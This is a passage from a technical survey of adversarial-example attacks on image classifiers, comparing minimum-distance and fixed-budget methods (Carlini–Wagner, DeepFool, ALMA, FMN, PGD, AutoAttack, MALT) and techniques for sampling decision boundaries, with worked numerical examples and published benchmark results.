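3. If the classifier now predicts t, try a smaller c. If not, try a larger one.
4. Repeat, halving the range of possible values each time, and keep the result from the smallest c that worked.

Suppose that C is the target in the example, and that the search for c starts between 0 and 1. The input reaches the boundary with c = 0.5 and c = 0.25, but stops short of it, at x₂ = 0.375, with c = 0.125. The next value, 0.1875, works, and the range narrows toward 1/6. On a real network, the smallest successful c usually gives a better result, because with a large c, distance has little influence on the early steps.

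Carlini and Wagner tested this on MNIST with values of c from 0.01 to 100. The search rarely succeeded with c below 0.1. It always succeeded with c above 1, but the perturbations were longer. The smallest successful c gave a perturbation within 5% of the best one in 70% of cases, and within 30% in 98% of cases.

This search takes many steps. To compare loss functions, "Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks" tried 20 values of c and ran Adam for 10,000 steps with each, or 200,000 steps for one image and one target. To find the nearest misclassified input, it attacked every wrong class and kept the closest result, which multiplies the work by nine on a dataset with ten classes. Many of these steps were unnecessary, since Adam came within 5% of its final result in 1,000 steps in 92% of runs.

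#### Keeping pixels in range

Carlini and Wagner compared three ways of keeping pixel values between 0 and 1. One can clip the picture after each step, but this interferes with optimisers that carry momentum from one step to the next. One can instead clip inside the loss function. A pixel that has gone far out of range then has a gradient of zero, so the search can't tell that it should come back. The third way is to write each pixel as

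x_i + δ_i = ½(tanh(w_i) + 1)

and search over w_i, which can take any value. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, the pixel always stays in range. The disadvantage is that pixels near either end move slowly. A pixel value of 0.5 changes at a rate of 0.5 per unit of w_i, but a value of 0.99 changes at a rate of only about 0.02. A value of exactly 0 or 1 would need an infinite w_i, so the code uses a factor slightly larger than ½.

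Carlini and Wagner chose the tanh formula for their L2 attack, although their results don't show that it is better than clipping after each step. With random targets and the logit margin, the mean perturbation on MNIST was 3.47 with tanh, 4.11 with clipping inside the loss and 3.41 with clipping after each step. Several later attacks clip after each step.

Image files usually store each pixel value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and rounding to these values can move an input that is only just misclassified back across the boundary. When this happened, Carlini and Wagner changed one pixel value at a time until the image was misclassified again. This never failed in their experiments.

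#### Other norms

The L∞ norm needs a different penalty because its gradient acts only on the largest change. If two pixels have changed by almost the same amount, the search alternates between them, reducing one while the other grows. Carlini and Wagner therefore penalise every change that exceeds a cap. The cap starts at 1 and shrinks by 10% each time all the changes fit under it.

The L0 attack runs the L2 attack, finds the pixel whose change contributes least to the error, and permanently restores that pixel to its original value. It repeats these steps until the L2 attack fails. With random targets on MNIST, it changed 16 pixels on average, compared with 45 for the better version of an earlier attack that adds pixels to the set it changes instead of removing them.

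### DeepFool's repeated linear step

DeepFool, by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, needs no penalty weight. It treats the logits as linear, moves to where the nearest boundary would then be, and repeats:

1. Make the first-order estimate of the distance to the tie with each wrong class.
2. Move to the estimated tie with the nearest class.
3. Stop if the predicted class has changed. Otherwise, start again from the new point.

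Starting from the origin in the example, DeepFool picks class C and moves to (0, 0.5). A step towards the strongest rival would go to (1, 0), which is twice as far. The scores are exactly tied at (0, 0.5), so an implementation has to step slightly further to produce an error.

Comparing all the rival classes requires the gradient of every logit, which takes ten backward passes through the network per step on CIFAR-10. For ImageNet's 1,000 classes, comparing only those with the highest logits is more practical.

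DeepFool stops at the first misclassified input it finds, even if a closer one exists. If C's logit is 6x₂ + 24x₂², it stops at x₂ = 0.5, twice the true distance. With many coordinates, it can also move in the wrong direction, because its first step follows the gradient at the original input and later steps only add to that step, even if the nearest boundary point lies elsewhere.

Carlini and Wagner compared their attack with their own implementation of DeepFool. The table gives mean L2 distances when any wrong class counted as a success. Both attacks succeeded on every image.

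| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 2.11 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 1.36 | 0.17 | 0.32 |

DeepFool's distances were 1.6 to 5 times as long as those of the Carlini–Wagner attack. But the Carlini–Wagner attack was typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier L2 and L∞ attacks, and its advantage in distance was smaller for L∞. For the easiest target on CIFAR-10, an earlier attack that repeats small steps based on gradient signs had a mean L∞ distance of 0.0078, compared with 0.0092 for Carlini and Wagner's. This contradicts their claim that their attacks found closer misclassified inputs than earlier ones in every norm and on every dataset.

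### MarginAttack

Zhang and colleagues designed MarginAttack to be nearly as fast as DeepFool while also correcting its search direction. The method alternates between two moves and uses a target margin of −0.01, or τ = −0.01 in the notation for squared losses.

The restoration move is the first-order step from the current point towards m = τ. The projection move then shortens the perturbation. The L2 version moves the point back towards the original input but removes the part of that step that would change the margin, so the point moves along the boundary. (The printed formula for removing that part has the wrong sign.) The L∞ version shortens the perturbation by a set fraction and leaves the next restoration move to correct the margin.

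Suppose the original input is the origin and the search starts from (0.3, 0.4), where the margin m is 0.6 and C is the strongest rival. A full restoration move raises x₂ by 0.61/6, to about 0.502, which makes the perturbation 0.58 long. A projection move that goes halfway back along the boundary reaches (0.15, 0.502) and shortens the perturbation to 0.52. Further moves approach (0, 0.502), the nearest point with a margin of −0.01. DeepFool would have stopped after crossing the boundary near x₁ = 0.3.

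The first ten restoration moves compare the rival classes to find the nearest, as DeepFool does. After that, the nearest rival is usually also the strongest, so the search moves toward the strongest. The last 20 moves only restore the margin, so that the search doesn't end on a correctly classified input. When a pixel reaches the limit of its range during a restoration move, the other pixels make up the rest of the change.

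#### The convergence claim

Zhang and colleagues prove that MarginAttack converges to a local minimum if it gets close enough to one and several conditions hold there. The length of the margin's gradient must stay above some positive number. The boundary may curve towards the original input, but in the L2 case no more tightly than a sphere centred on that input. The gradient may jump, as it does in networks built from linear pieces and where two rival classes tie.

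This guarantee is useful for the last part of a search, but it doesn't show that the search will reach the right neighbourhood or that the local minimum is the closest misclassified input overall. The theorem also requires each restoration move to be shorter than the full first-order step. The L2 experiments used full steps, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover them.

#### Comparison with other attacks

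The table shows how often three attacks found an error within a given L2 distance. The times are for one batch of images (200 for MNIST and CIFAR-10, 100 for ImageNet) on the same graphics processor.

| Attack | MNIST, within 1.73 | CIFAR-10, within 25/255 | ImageNet, within 50/255 | Seconds per batch, same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 69.9% | 52.6% | 66.3% | 1.1, 21, 44 |
| Carlini–Wagner, 5 values of c | 85.9% | 71.7% | 71.0% | 9, 169, 872 |
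| Carlini–Wagner, 10 values of c | 86.0% | 71.8% | not run | 16, 350, not run |
| MarginAttack | 88.4% | 73.9% | 74.9% | 3, 51, 249 |

MarginAttack found more errors than the Carlini–Wagner attack in less time, but the table's success rates and times were measured under different settings. Zhang and colleagues gave MarginAttack ten random starts when measuring success rates on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but only one when measuring times. For the timing, they also cut the Carlini–Wagner attack from 2,000 steps per value of c to 200. The extra starts can't explain the whole advantage, because MarginAttack had only one start on ImageNet, where its lead was largest.

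On an adversarially trained MNIST network, with an L∞ limit of 0.3, MarginAttack caused errors on 11.16% of images, just behind the best published attack at 11.21%. The other attacks were fixed-budget searches, which look for any error within a set distance, so MarginAttack did well at a task the others were designed for.

### Augmented Lagrangian attacks

The binary search for c is slow because each value requires a new minimisation, and the best value can differ by orders of magnitude between images. Augmented Lagrangian methods instead adjust the weight during the search by estimating the Lagrange multiplier, which is how much the squared distance must grow per unit decrease in the margin. In the example, the multiplier at the solution is 1/6, the value the binary search had to find by trial.

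The standard version minimises the distance plus a penalty, updates the multiplier and repeats. Rony, Granger and colleagues (2020), in *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks*, found this too slow for attacks and updated the multiplier at every step. Their method, ALMA, measures the margin as the ratio

d = m / (z_(1) − z_(3))

which is Croce and Hein's DLR loss with its sign reversed. The penalty depends on d, the multiplier μ and a second number, ρ, that controls how sharply the penalty rises. It equals μd + μρd² + ρ²d³/6 when d is positive or zero, and μd/(1 − ρd) when d is negative. Each step works as follows:

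1. Compute d at the current input.
2. Compute the slope of the penalty at d, and move μ part of the way towards it.
3. Take a gradient step to reduce the distance plus the penalty, then clip the pixels to their valid range.
4. Every ten steps, raise ρ by 20% if the search has found no error yet and d has not fallen by at least 5%.

At the end, the method returns the closest error from any step.

At the origin, d is 2/3. Both μ and ρ start at 1, so the slope is 1 + 4/3 + 2/9, or about 2.56. In the 1,000-step version, μ moves a tenth of the way to this value, to 1.16, so the next step pushes harder towards the boundary. If the input had already crossed to d = −0.1, the slope would be 0.83, and μ would fall, giving more weight to reducing the distance. Without this gradual change, μ jumped up and down on one MNIST image, and the final perturbation had length 2.13 instead of 1.71.

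ALMA works with any distance that has a gradient, including measures of visible difference such as CIEDE2000, which measures how different two colours look. On CIFAR-10, ALMA found misclassified inputs at a median CIEDE2000 distance of 0.78 using 1,000 forward passes, while a version of the Carlini–Wagner attack reached 0.93 using 6,729.

### Constrained minimisation, one rival at a time

Researchers can also measure distances to the boundary with a general-purpose solver. Theunissen, Mouton and Davel (2023) did this in *The Missing Margin* to study how errors in training data affect the boundary. For each rival class j, they minimised the squared L2 distance subject to z_y = z_j, then kept the shortest result. Because an exact tie is practically impossible to find numerically, they accepted a gap of at most 0.001 between the two logits. They used a standard augmented Lagrangian method from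 the NLopt library.

A point where z_y = z_j isn't on the decision boundary if a third class has a higher logit than both. Taking the minimum over all the rivals removes this problem if the solver finds the true minimum for each. If class k has the highest logit at a tie between y and j, the straight line from the original input to that point first crosses a tie between y and k, so that tie is closer.

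In the example, the tolerance of 0.001 corresponds to a distance of only about 0.0002 towards C. A point within the tolerance can lie on either side of the boundary, so it is acceptable for measuring distance but may not be an adversarial example.

The method is slow. Theunissen and colleagues had 8.91 million separate problems to solve, covering 99 networks, 10,000 training images and nine rival classes per image, and they used 240 processor cores on ten servers. They chose the method because they considered it the most precise available. They found that images with deliberately wrong labels were, on average, closer to the boundary than correctly labelled images in the same networks.

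Mouton's later work, *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024), casts doubt on that precision. It compared the solver with a modified version of DeepFool on 500 training images for each of ten CIFAR-10 networks. This version takes a fraction of each DeepFool step, clips the pixel values, and can step back after crossing the boundary. It normally stops when the distance settles rather than when the prediction changes.

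With steps of 25%, 50% or 75%, the search found shorter mean distances than the solver did, and the smallest steps gave the shortest distances. Smaller steps let the search correct its direction more often, but it then needed more of them, though it usually settled in far fewer than 100. The solver's small tolerance guaranteed that its points were close to a boundary, but not that they were the closest ones.

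### Starting from a misclassified input

All the searches so far can start at or near the original input and move outwards. Finlay, Pooladian and Oberman (2019), in *The LogBarrier Adversarial Attack*, start from an error and move inwards. In the sign convention used for m, they minimise

‖δ‖₂² − λ log(−m)

The second term is a barrier, which grows without limit as m approaches zero from below and so keeps the input on the wrong side. The steps are:

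1. Add increasing amounts of random noise to the original image until the classifier gets it wrong.
2. Take gradient steps to reduce the sum, clipping the pixels each time.
3. If a step makes the prediction correct, go halfway back towards the previous point, and repeat until the error returns.
4. When the input hardly moves, or after a set number of steps, multiply λ by 0.75 and continue.

In the example, the minimum towards C is at x₂ = 0.585 for λ = 0.1, 0.510 for λ = 0.01 and 0.501 for λ = 0.001. As λ shrinks, the input approaches the boundary but never reaches it, so the method needs no negative target margin. But the result can depend on where the search starts. A search that starts on B's side, well below the region classified as C, ends near (1, 0), at twice the shortest distance.

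The default settings allow about 3,000 gradient steps for L2 and 25,000 for L∞. On MNIST, the mean L2 distance was close to that of the Carlini–Wagner attack (1.29 versus 1.27). On a deep CIFAR-10 network, it was much shorter (0.121 versus 0.239), though an attack that uses only the predicted class, without gradients, did slightly better (0.111). The other attacks mostly ran with the default settings of a software library, so more careful tuning might have narrowed the gaps.

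Finlay and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results don't support their claim that their attack easily overcomes defences that shrink gradients by rescaling the logits. Within an L∞ distance of 8/255, the attack succeeded on 98.7% of images before the rescaling and 54.4% after it, although rescaling doesn't move the boundary. If the barrier had used logits, rescaling them by s should have made no difference, because log(−sm) = log s + log(−m), and the constant log s has no gradient. The drop suggests that the barrier used probabilities instead.

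### Adjusting the allowed radius

Another group of methods controls the length of the perturbation directly. Decoupled direction and norm (DDN) does this for L2, and Fast Minimum-Norm (FMN), by Pintor and colleagues, extends the idea to other norms. FMN keeps a current radius and repeats three operations:

1. Take a gradient step that lowers the margin.
2. Shrink the radius if the current input is misclassified, and widen it if not.
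3. Bring the perturbation back within the radius.

Suppose the search is heading towards C in the example with a radius of 0.6, and changes the radius by 5% at a time. The radius shrinks to 0.57, 0.54, 0.51 and then 0.49, where the prediction is correct again, so the radius widens to 0.51. It keeps moving back and forth around the true distance of 0.5. Reducing the percentage over time narrows these swings. The method has no penalty weight to find, and each step needs only one forward and one backward pass.

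### Distances and model calls compared

Rony and colleagues compared these L2 attacks on 1,000 images from each of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each dataset, they used one ordinary network and two adversarially trained ones, and took the geometric mean of the three median distances. FAB is the fast adaptive boundary attack, which Ngnawé and colleagues used to measure distances. The last row is a search within a fixed distance limit using the DLR loss, which Rony and colleagues repeated with different limits to find the smallest one that worked.

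| Attack | CIFAR-10 distance | Forward passes | ImageNet distance | Forward passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner, 9 values of c | 0.40 | 7,976 | 0.57 | 7,248 |
| DDN | 0.42 | 1,000 | 0.50 | 1,000 |
| FAB | 0.41 | 201 | 0.35 | 1,810 |
| FMN, short | 0.43 | 100 | 0.38 | 100 |
| FMN, long | 0.40 | 1,000 | 0.36 | 1,000 |
| ALMA, short | 0.40 | 100 | 0.38 | 100 |
| ALMA, long | 0.38 | 1,000 | 0.35 | 1,000 |
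| Repeated fixed-budget search | 0.38 | 5,345 | 0.34 | 6,096 |

The number of backward passes was similar except for FAB, which needed 1,000 on CIFAR-10 and 900 on ImageNet. ALMA matched the Carlini–Wagner distance on CIFAR-10 with about one eightieth of the forward passes. Giving the Carlini–Wagner attack ten times as many steps did not improve its median on either dataset. The repeated fixed-budget search did as well as any of the specialised methods, but it needed five or six times as much computation as the long version of ALMA.

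The attacks differ more clearly in success rate than in distance. On one MNIST network with a strong defence, the Carlini–Wagner attack succeeded on only 3% of images. Across four MNIST networks, the long version of ALMA always succeeded, with a typical distance of 1.61. The long version of FMN succeeded on about 96% of images, with a typical distance of 1.77.

FMN was better for the L1 norm, with a median distance on ImageNet of 7.58 compared with 12.10 for ALMA. Rony and colleagues point out that FMN also failed on about 6% of the images, but they count these as images the attack never perturbs successfully, so failures can only raise the median. FMN's shorter distance is therefore a real advantage on most images, but ALMA is safer when every image needs a result.

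As of 2026, ALMA, FMN and FAB still seem to be practical choices for measuring distances, though their ranking depends on the network, the norm and the number of steps. The Carlini–Wagner attack is now used mainly as a baseline, and DeepFool as a baseline and for quick first estimates. MarginAttack and the log-barrier attack appear to be mostly of historical interest. After Mouton's comparison, it is hard to justify using general-purpose solvers on large numbers of images.

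## Searching within a fixed limit, one rival class at a time

With a limit of ε on the length of the perturbation, a fixed-budget search tries to

minimise m(x + δ) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, with x + δ a valid input

People who test a classifier usually run such a search on every test image and report the share of images that the classifier still labels correctly. If the search misses adversarial examples, the classifier looks more robust than it is. The search can miss them when it follows the strongest rival class but the boundary with another class is closer.

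### Projected gradient descent

The standard fixed-budget search is projected gradient descent. Applied to the margin, it works as follows:

1. Start from a random point within the limit.
2. Take a step of size η that lowers the margin. For an L∞ limit, change every coordinate by η according to the sign of its gradient entry. For an L2 limit, move a distance η straight against the gradient.
3. If the new point is outside the limit, project it back. For L∞, clip the change to each coordinate to between −ε and ε. For L2, shorten the perturbation to length ε. Then clip the pixels to their valid range.
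4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, often 100 times, and stop early if the classifier makes an error.
5. If there is still no error, restart from another random point.

The result depends heavily on the step size. A common recipe uses gradient signs, cross-entropy and a fixed step of about ε/10. Gowal and colleagues found this recipe suboptimal on every dataset and network they had tested over a year. They usually start with Adam and a step size of 0.1, which they divide by ten halfway through and again after three quarters of the steps. They suggest tuning these settings with a single start, then using the remaining computation for restarts.

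Croce and Hein automated the choice of step size in APGD (Auto-PGD). The step size starts at 2ε, and the method checks progress at preset times, first after 22% of the steps. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps improved the loss, or if the best value has stalled, it halves the step size and continues from the best point so far. With the margin as the loss, average accuracy across 43 networks was about one percentage point lower under APGD than under the fixed-step version that most often did best.

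### How the strongest rival misleads the search

In the three-class example, a margin search from the origin with an L∞ limit of 0.6 moves toward B and ends at (0.6, 0), where the point is still correctly classified. An L2 limit of 0.6 gives the same result. With a step size of 0.2, the search reaches (0.6, 0) in three steps. Each further step moves the point to (0.8, 0), and the projection returns it to (0.6, 0). The boundary with C is within the limit, at distance 0.5, but the search keeps moving toward B, whose boundary is beyond the limit.

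Random starts help only if at least one falls where C is the strongest rival. Small steps from there lead to (0, 0.6), where the margin is −0.6, while small steps from anywhere else lead to (0.6, 0). The successful starting points make up about 33% of the allowed disc, so two random starts find the error 56% of the time, five starts 87% and ten starts 98%.

### MultiTargeted search

Gowal and colleagues' remedy, MultiTargeted, runs projected gradient descent separately for each wrong class j and minimises the single gap z_y − z_j. Splitting the problem in this way loses nothing, because the margin is the smallest of these gaps:

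min_δ m(x + δ) = min_{j ≠ y} min_δ [z_y(x + δ) − z_j(x + δ)]

In the example, the run against B ends at (0.6, 0) and fails, but the run against C reaches (0, 0.6) from any starting point.

Gowal and colleagues prove that one run per wrong class always finds the lowest margin if the logits are linear within the limit and the allowed set is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Each gap is then linear too, so a search that follows it downhill can't get stuck above its lowest value. The margin itself can still have several low points, because different rivals determine it in different places. Gowal and colleagues also construct non-convex sets for which ordinary search is more likely to find the lowest margin.

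The two illustrations use three classes and an input with one coordinate, which may move left or right by at most ε. Moving right raises the logit of one rival, but not enough to cause an error. Moving left raises the other rival's logit until it wins. In the first illustration, ordinary search goes the wrong way from half of the starting points, so two random starts succeed 75% of the time. In the second, the rival that can win overtakes the other only near the left end. Two starts then succeed 25% of the time, which means about 13% of starting points work. MultiTargeted always succeeds with two runs.

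To measure how often this happens outside hand-picked cases, they drew a million random linear classifiers with three classes. Where an error was possible, ordinary search with two starts found one 96.16% of the time. It never failed when both wrong classes were within reach, but its success rate fell to 92.39% when only one was. With more classes, it also did worse when fewer wrong classes were within reach. The problem is therefore likely to be most serious for robust networks, where an attack can reach few of the wrong classes.

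### Results on trained networks

The table compares ordinary search with MultiTargeted, each limited to 180,000 steps per image. Ordinary search used 180 random starts, and MultiTargeted used 20 for each of nine rival classes. All five networks used adversarial training, and TRADES is a variant of it.

| Network | L∞ limit | Accuracy, ordinary search | Accuracy, MultiTargeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard adversarial training | 8/255 | 44.51% | 44.05% |
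| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 0.031 | 53.70% | 53.07% |
| MNIST, public network | 0.3 | 88.49% | 88.89% |
| MNIST, Gowal and colleagues' network | 0.3 | 91.98% | 92.96% |
| MNIST, their smaller network | 0.3 | 74.13% | 73.56% |

MultiTargeted found more errors than ordinary search on CIFAR-10, where a single start per rival class did better than hundreds of ordinary restarts. Ordinary search did better on the two larger MNIST networks. Gowal and colleagues attribute this to curvature in the logits. They sampled the logits' gradients at 100 random points around test images. The gradients shared a few main directions in the CIFAR-10 networks, a sign that the logits are nearly linear, but varied more in the larger MNIST networks. If the logits curve, even a run against the right rival class can get stuck, so the number of starting points matters more. With nine times as many starts, MultiTargeted roughly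 matched ordinary search on both larger MNIST networks.

The paper also claims first place on a public MNIST leaderboard with an accuracy of 88.36%, obtained by alternating MultiTargeted with ordinary margin search. Ordinary search alone reached 88.21% with slightly less computation.

On ImageNet, with a limit of 16/255, MultiTargeted was the stronger attack on all three networks, even when it tried only the two highest-scoring rival classes. Under ordinary search, a network with extra "denoising" layers looked more robust than the same design without them, but under MultiTargeted the two were about equally robust.

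### Guided margin attacks

Trying rivals one at a time gets expensive as their number grows. Sriramanan, Addepalli and colleagues (2020), in *Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses*, instead try to improve the direction of a single run. Their Guided Adversarial Margin Attack (GAMA) minimises

p_y − p_r − λ‖p(x + δ) − p(x)‖₂²

where p without a subscript is the whole list of probabilities. The extra term rewards any change in the probabilities, and its gradient gives most weight to the classes whose probabilities have already changed most. The weight λ falls steadily to zero during the run, so the last steps minimise the probability margin alone.

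Suppose random noise moves the example's input from the origin to (0, 0.15). B is still the strongest rival, but C's probability has risen from 0.042 to 0.097. The probability margin alone gives the direction (0.36, 0.40), while adding the extra term with λ = 25 gives (0.66, 3.01), which points mostly towards C. If the noise had moved the input to (0, −0.15), the extra term would have pushed it further from C. The extra term therefore amplifies the effect of the starting noise, which can be unhelpful.

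On ten CIFAR-10 networks, a single 100-step run of GAMA left accuracy at most 0.39 percentage points higher than MultiTargeted did with the five highest-scoring rivals and 500 steps. When GAMA was given five restarts, so that both methods used the same amount of computation, neither was consistently better. Applying GAMA's guidance to each of the five rivals in turn beat both methods on every network, lowering accuracy by 0.08 to 0.40 points more than GAMA with restarts. Guidance and separate runs for each rival are therefore worth combining when there is enough computation for both.

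For searches of about ten steps, Sriramanan and colleagues recommend a version based on the Frank–Wolfe method. Each new perturbation is a weighted average of the current one and the corner of the allowed cube given by the signs of the gradient. This average always stays inside the cube, so the method needs no projection back into it.

### AutoAttack's four attacks

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack to need no tuning for each new defence. It has four parts with fixed settings:

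- APGD with cross-entropy, without choosing a rival, for 100 steps.
- APGD with a version of the DLR loss that targets one rival at a time, for 100 steps against each of the nine highest-scoring rivals.
- The fast adaptive boundary attack (FAB), a minimum-norm search, against the same number of rivals.
- Square Attack, which makes random changes to square patches of the image and keeps those that help. It uses up to 5,000 forward passes and no gradients.

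An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein chose to target rival classes separately after comparing this with ordinary restarts of the DLR search. On 35 of 36 networks for datasets other than MNIST, nine runs, each targeting a different rival, found more errors than five ordinary restarts. The largest difference was between 48.41% accuracy under ordinary restarts and 35.93% under the targeted runs. Nine runs use more computation than five, which slightly favours the targeted runs, but Gowal and colleagues also found targeting separate rivals more effective on CIFAR-10 when both methods used equal computation. On MNIST, ordinary restarts were usually better.

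The four attacks fail on different defences, as the accuracies in the table show.

| Network | No attack | Cross-entropy | DLR, nine rivals | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 87.14% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| CIFAR-10, replacement for the usual training loss | 93.52% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-10, discontinuous network | 79.28% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |
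| MNIST, adversarial training | 98.53% | 90.57% | 90.57% | 93.69% | 88.56% | 88.50% |

The discontinuous network gives misleading gradients, so targeting every rival would not have fixed the gradient-based searches. Square Attack did best on that network because it doesn't use gradients. Across 49 networks, AutoAttack found lower accuracy than the defences' papers had reported in all but one case, and by more than 10 points in 13 cases. AutoAttack is still in common use. For example, *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) runs it on 1,024 validation images per network.

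### Cost against coverage

With ten classes, trying every rival for 100 steps takes 900 steps per image, which is usually feasible. With 1,000 classes it takes 99,900, so the search has to be limited to a few rivals. The simplest way is to try those with the highest logits, but this can repeat the mistake of the margin search. In the example, a search limited to one rival would try only B.

In *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024) instead rank the rivals by the first-order estimate of distance, which puts C ahead of B. On ImageNet, they calculate the estimate for the 100 wrong classes with the highest logits and run APGD against the nine with the smallest estimates. On two images where AutoAttack had failed, they succeeded by targeting the classes ranked 18th and 52nd by logit. Calculating the estimate for all 1,000 classes gave no further improvement on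 the network they tested.

MALT needs at most 1,900 forward and backward passes per image, while AutoAttack needs up to 9,727. MALT was about five times as fast on ImageNet and 3.5 times as fast on CIFAR-100. On five ImageNet networks, accuracy under MALT was only 0.02 to 0.06 percentage points lower than under AutoAttack, a difference of one to three images out of 5,000. Melamed and colleagues derive their ranking from L2 distances but test it with L∞ limits, for which the matching gradient norm is L1. MALT also has no gradient-free part, so it is a poor substitute for AutoAttack on a defence that might distort gradients.

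Xie and colleagues get a similar saving by combining their probability-margin attack with APGD runs against separate rivals. On all 29 networks, the pair reduced accuracy to 0.02 to 0.15 points below AutoAttack's and took about a quarter of the time. They then added other attacks to their own, for a total of 17. The final accuracy was at most 0.18 points below AutoAttack's on nine of the ten CIFAR-10 networks and 0.99 points below on the tenth. For most adversarially trained networks, then, adding many similar attacks helps little once the search has covered the main rivals.

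Restarts are worth more of the available steps when the logits curve sharply within the limit, as in the larger MNIST networks. A short trial can show whether the logits curve this way. If several runs against the same rival end at very different margins, more starting points should help. If they end at about the same margin, the remaining steps are better used on other rivals.

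## Sampling and measuring the boundary itself

A search for adversarial examples can stop at any misclassified input, even one well past the decision boundary. Other tasks, such as measuring how the boundary curves, need inputs whose margin is as close to zero as possible. Three basic procedures find such inputs.

| Procedure | What it needs from the network | How close it gets |
|---|---|---|
| Bisection | Predicted classes | Halves the error at every step |
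| Signed step that turns back | Probabilities and gradients | Probability gaps of 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ |
| Newton-type projection | Scores and gradients | Roughly squares a small error at every step, but may fail |

### Bisection between two classes

Bisection starts from two inputs with different predicted classes. It tests the midpoint of the segment between them, keeps a half whose ends have different classes, and repeats. In the three-class example, the classifier predicts A at the origin and C at (0, 0.6). The first midpoints are at x₂ = 0.3, 0.45, 0.525 and 0.4875, and after ten halvings the remaining interval is about 0.0006 long. If the segment crosses the boundary several times, bisection finds one of the crossings, which need not be the nearest.

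A search for the boundary between two particular classes can also run into a third class. For example, the midpoint of the line from (1.2, 0) in B's region to (0, 0.6) in C's region is (0.6, 0.3), where the classifier predicts A. A search for A's boundary avoids this problem because every other class counts as the other side of the boundary.

### DeepDIG's borderline samples

Karimi, Derr and Tang (2019), in *Characterizing the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, reduce such failures by bisecting between two inputs that are already close together. Their method, DeepDIG, uses autoencoders, which are networks that learn to reproduce their input. For two classes s and t, it works as follows:

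1. One autoencoder alters an image of class s slightly, so that the classifier predicts t.
2. A second autoencoder alters the result so that the classifier predicts s again.
3. Bisection between the two altered images stops when the probabilities of s and t differ by less than 0.0001. It gives up if a midpoint falls in a third class.

Each autoencoder minimises the squared change to the image plus 0.8 times the cross-entropy loss for its target class. If classes s and t together have nearly all the probability, a gap of 0.0001 between their probabilities corresponds to a logit margin of about 0.0002.

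Karimi and colleagues compared DeepDIG with two baselines that bisect directly between training images. One pairs the images at random, and the other pairs each image with the nearest one on the other side of the boundary, measured by the network's internal features. The table shows how often bisection succeeded for the digits 1 and 2 in MNIST and for automobiles and birds in CIFAR-10.

| Network | DeepDIG | Random pairs | Nearest pairs |
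|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, convolutional | 98.7% | 79.3% | 86.5% |
| MNIST, fully connected | 99.2% | 48.5% | 22.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 70.6% | 12.1% | 13.6% |
| CIFAR-10, GoogLeNet | 73.7% | 14.0% | 38.5% |

On two networks for FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, DeepDIG succeeded 93% and 99% of the time, while the baselines succeeded between 8% and 33% of the time. These rates exclude images on which an autoencoder failed, which happened at most about 1% of the time.

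The final probability gaps averaged about 0.00004, but they don't show which method is better because all three methods share a stopping rule. The paper lists three baseline gaps of 0.0004 or more, which are probably misprints because they exceed the stopping threshold. The images differ more clearly, since the baselines often produced a blend of trousers and a pullover, while DeepDIG's samples looked like real clothes. However, DeepDIG's CIFAR-10 samples lost their colours, and Karimi and colleagues judged realism only by eye.

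### A signed step that turns back

Schlögl, Kupek and Böhme (2021), in *iNNformant*, needed inputs much closer to the boundary. Different types of processor round numbers slightly differently, which shifts a network's boundary by a tiny amount. An input between the shifted boundaries gets different classes on different processors, so its predicted class reveals which type of processor ran the network, rather than which network it was.

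Each step of their search changes every pixel by the same amount, following the signs of the gradient. The search moves towards the boundary while the prediction is correct and turns back after crossing it, as a search with the squared target loss does. The step size is a constant, α, times the gap between the two highest probabilities, so the steps shrink near the boundary.

The search can fail if α is too large or too small. Suppose the same rule moves x₂ in the example, starting from 0.6, where the classifier predicts C. With α = 0.2, x₂ goes to 0.544, 0.519 and 0.508, approaching the boundary at 0.5. With α = 1, it goes to 0.322, 0.766 and 0.118, crossing the boundary and landing farther from it each time. If α is too small, the search stalls because the gap shrinks faster than the input moves. Schlögl and colleagues used α = 10⁻⁴ and temporarily enlarged the step whenever two successive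 predictions were identical.

The search first runs on a local computer until the gap is below 10⁻⁶, or ideally 10⁻⁷. In 32-bit arithmetic, neighbouring numbers around 0.5 are 3 × 10⁻⁸ to 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart, so a gap of 10⁻⁷ is only a few rounding units wide. The search then also uses gradients from the other processors, until one of four processor types gives a different class from the rest.

Starting from 400 test images per dataset, this worked for 70.5% of images on FashionMNIST and 28.25% on CIFAR-10. The search reached the boundary more often than that, because an image counted as a success only if different processors also gave it different labels. One successful image was classified as a "shirt" with 50.00011% confidence on an AMD processor and as a "coat" with 49.99996% confidence on an older Intel one. Schlögl and colleagues chose the least altered images to assemble sets that could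 identify all four processor types. Every image in these sets had a peak signal-to-noise ratio above 70 dB, which makes the changes very hard to see.

### Projection onto a level set

The decision boundary is the zero level set of the margin, meaning the set of inputs where the margin is zero. In *Controlling Neural Level Sets*, Atzmon, Haim and colleagues (2019) move points towards the boundary by repeating the Gauss–Newton step for the squared target loss with τ = 0. They use 10 to 20 steps on neural networks.

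The steps can converge quickly, as in the curved example where C's logit is 6x₂/(1 + x₂) and the boundary with A is at x₂ = 1. From x₂ = 2, the steps lead to 0.5, 0.875, 0.992 and 0.99997. Each error is half the square of the previous one.

The same method can find points where several equations hold at once. In the original example, if A must tie with both B and C, a single step from the origin reaches the corner at (1, 0.5). Bisection would almost never hit such a point.

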